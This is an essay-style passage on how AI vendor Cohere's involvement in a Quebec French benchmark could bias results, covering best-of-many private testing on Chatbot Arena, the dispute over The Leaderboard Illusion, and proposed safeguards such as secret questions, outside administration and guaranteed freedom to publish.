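A vendor can tilt a test in its own favour without intending to, by suggesting what to include. In the Laval team's tests, Cohere's Command A scored 7 points below Claude Opus 4.1 on Quebec words and 13 points below it on Quebec expressions. Both kinds of question are legitimate, but testing only words instead of only expressions would cut Cohere's deficit by almost half. Cohere's engineers know their business customers best and might sensibly propose testing formal letters instead of slang. If Cohere's models are also better at formal letters, that choice would raise their scores.

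Seeing the questions early gives a more direct advantage. Suppose a test has 500 questions and a model can answer 80% of them. If its developer sees 50 of them beforehand and the model learns the answers, its expected score rises to 82%. Readers could easily mistake a two-point gain for chance, even though it would favour the same company each time.

A score can be misleading even if nobody copies a test question into the training data. Staff who know that the test covers rent disputes and health cards can collect more documents about both. Users would benefit, because the model would answer questions on those subjects better. But the score would then overstate how well it answers questions on subjects outside the test, such as school enrolment.

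A vendor with a say over publication could also hold back unfavourable results or delay them until a better model is ready. Readers would then get too favourable a picture, even if every published figure were accurate.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Researchers from Cohere have studied how private access can distort a ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Sara Hooker, who led Cohere Labs at the time, was one of the paper's 13 authors.

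*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that a handful of companies could test several versions of a model privately before release and withdraw scores. One company tested 27 private variants. According to the paper, being able to choose the best score biased the ranking in favour of these companies.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even when all the models are equally good. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each of which would get 80% of questions right in the long run. On a test of 100 questions, luck typically moves a score by about 4 points either way. If each version's luck is independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average. A developer who published only that score would be reporting a 7-point improvement that does not exist. With 4,000 questions, the best would score only about 81%. Versions of the same model tend to miss the same questions,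 so the real inflation would usually be smaller, but it is still a good reason not to rely on a short test for Quebec.

How much companies gained on Chatbot Arena is disputed. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal, disputes a chart in the paper that it describes as showing a 100-point gain from testing 20 models. On the Elo scale, a common rating system for competitors, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of direct comparisons. The rebuttal describes a simulation of identical models in which the differences were negligible even after 50 variants, and puts the effect at about a tenth of the original figure. It also argues that the chart's result depends entirely on how widely the researchers assumed the scores would vary.

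A short calculation shows why that assumption matters so much. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

expected gain from choosing the best of 20 = 1.87 × standard deviation of the scores

A gain of 100 points therefore requires a standard deviation of about 54 points, while a standard deviation of 5 points would produce a gain of only 9. The scores of identical models differ only by luck in the votes, so they will be close together once enough people have voted. But a company that privately tests 27 variants has presumably made them different, and their scores could vary much more. The winner may then be a model that voters prefer, so its lead would not all be luck. Because the simulation uses identical models, it leaves out what a company gains by trying different designs on the same voters.

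LMArena, which runs the ranking, rejected several of the paper's claims. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it argued that the bias from choosing the best score "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. It promised that if more than ten models had been in private testing at once, it would mark a released model's score as provisional until that model had 2,000 fresh votes. On its current site, Arena also promises to state that all companies may test several variants before release. According to The Decoder, the operators also said that only the publicly released model enters the ranking, and that their code and millions of user interactions are open to inspection.

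Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed by the operators' first reply. He thought it skipped the most interesting point, that companies have an incentive to game a ranking if they can submit dozens of models and publish only the best score.

New votes correct for luck in private testing because they come from new comparisons. A fixed benchmark scores the released model on the same questions used in private testing, so any effect of luck remains in the score. A test of Quebec French could correct for this by scoring each model again on new questions after its release.

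Cohere competes with the large companies on Chatbot Arena, so its researchers also had an interest in that argument. But in the Quebec project, Cohere is the only AI vendor named as a partner. If private access turned out to be an advantage there, Cohere would have it.

### The case for involving Cohere

Leaving Cohere out would avoid these problems, but researchers would lose information that only a developer has. For example, Cohere can search its training data for test questions, which would settle the doubts about contamination for its own models. It could also supply versions of a model from successive stages of training, so that researchers could find out when the model starts to favour *déjeuner* over *dîner* and whether training for conversation causes this. Perplexity tests on models that outsiders cannot download are also simplest to run with the developer's help.

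Engineering help and money would be useful too. The Laval team couldn't test the largest open models on QFrBLiMP with its own hardware. Running existing tests is fairly cheap, but paying people across Quebec to write questions and judge answers costs much more, and a company could easily cover that.

Cohere's customers could also show researchers what people actually ask. Federal officials who use North, for example, may write many requests in French, and researchers could base test questions on these after removing personal details. But Cohere would often need customers, such as ministries, to help supply the requests, because one of its selling points is that organisations can run its models on their own machines.

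Involving the developer makes it more likely that someone will fix the faults a test reveals. Pineau told The Logic that Cohere's researchers would use feedback from early installations to improve its models. Jasmin Manseau, a lecturer at the University of Ottawa's business school, made a related argument about the 2025 federal agreement in the university's *Canada partners with Cohere to explore AI in the public service*. He supported inviting Canadian firms with the right expertise to think about how to modernise public services.

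Cohere's researchers have also published results unfavourable to the company. Robinson and colleagues found that Cohere's Command models were worse at keeping to a user's Arabic dialect after conversational training. Kreutzer and colleagues acknowledged that one of their own settings had inflated the scores of Cohere's Aya model. This record counts in the company's favour, although a paper on Arabic probably mattered less to a sale than a test of Quebec French would while Quebec is considering Cohere's products.

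Cohere accepts outside scrutiny in principle on AI safety and security. Its framework for managing AI risks lists third-party testing and support for independent research (Cohere, 2025). In September 2026, Gomez said that a small group of Silicon Valley companies should not dictate to the world how to protect itself from AI, according to *Les entreprises ne devraient pas s'autoréguler sur la sécurité en IA* (2026). Letting outsiders evaluate the French of Cohere's models as well would be consistent with these positions.

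### Which safeguards would help?

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it does not solve |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed test questions | Developers training models on the questions | The advantage of a vendor that helped to write them |
| Outside administration | A vendor repeating the test until it gets a good score | The administrator's own ties |
| Published scores for all vendors | Someone leaving out strong rivals or poor results | A choice of questions that favours one vendor |
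| Disclosed funding | Readers mistaking sponsored research for independent work | The sponsor's influence |
| Freedom to publish | A sponsor blocking an unwelcome paper | Researchers' reluctance to offend a partner |

The announcement of 27 May describes none of these safeguards in full. It comes closest on funding, where it says that Cohere "will support research" but not how much support it will give or in what form. Cohere and Mila had not yet concluded their agreement, so they could still include all five safeguards.

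Keeping the questions secret works only if Cohere can't see them. If its staff wrote half the questions and its rivals saw none, secrecy would give Cohere a bigger advantage than publishing the whole test. Mila could write and store the scored questions itself and share only a practice set. Mila could also download Command A+ and run it on its own machines, so that no question would reach Cohere. This is impossible for models available only online, because each question has to pass through the developer's servers. Replacing some questions every year would limit the damage from any leak.

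Université Laval would be a natural choice to administer the test, because its researchers built the existing benchmarks of Quebec French. In August 2026, Université Laval (2026) announced a secure facility for trying out AI in public services, with $2.1 million from the Quebec government over two years and a possible $1 million for a third. But its partner in that project is the ministry that signed the agreement with Cohere, and the university institute involved received Anthropic's credits. It may be impossible to find a Quebec institution with the right expertise and no ties to a vendor or government. It would be more realistic for Mila and Laval each to run the same questions on the same models and publish any differences, so that a mistake or bias at one institution would be easier to spot.

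Whoever runs the test should choose the models and settings in advance and publish the score of every version tested. Changing the temperature setting alone can reverse a comparison, as it did for Aya. The test should include models from Cohere's main competitors and smaller Canadian suppliers, and each company should have the same chance to point out technical errors before publication.

A funding statement should cover staff time, computing power and free access to models as well as cash. It should also list positions such as Pineau's, so readers do not have to look them up.

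The freedom to publish has to be in the contract before anyone knows the results. Cohere could have a few weeks to identify confidential information, but no right to block a paper because its models did badly. If Mila and Cohere announced the planned tests and a publication date at the start, outsiders would know when a result was overdue and could ask for it.
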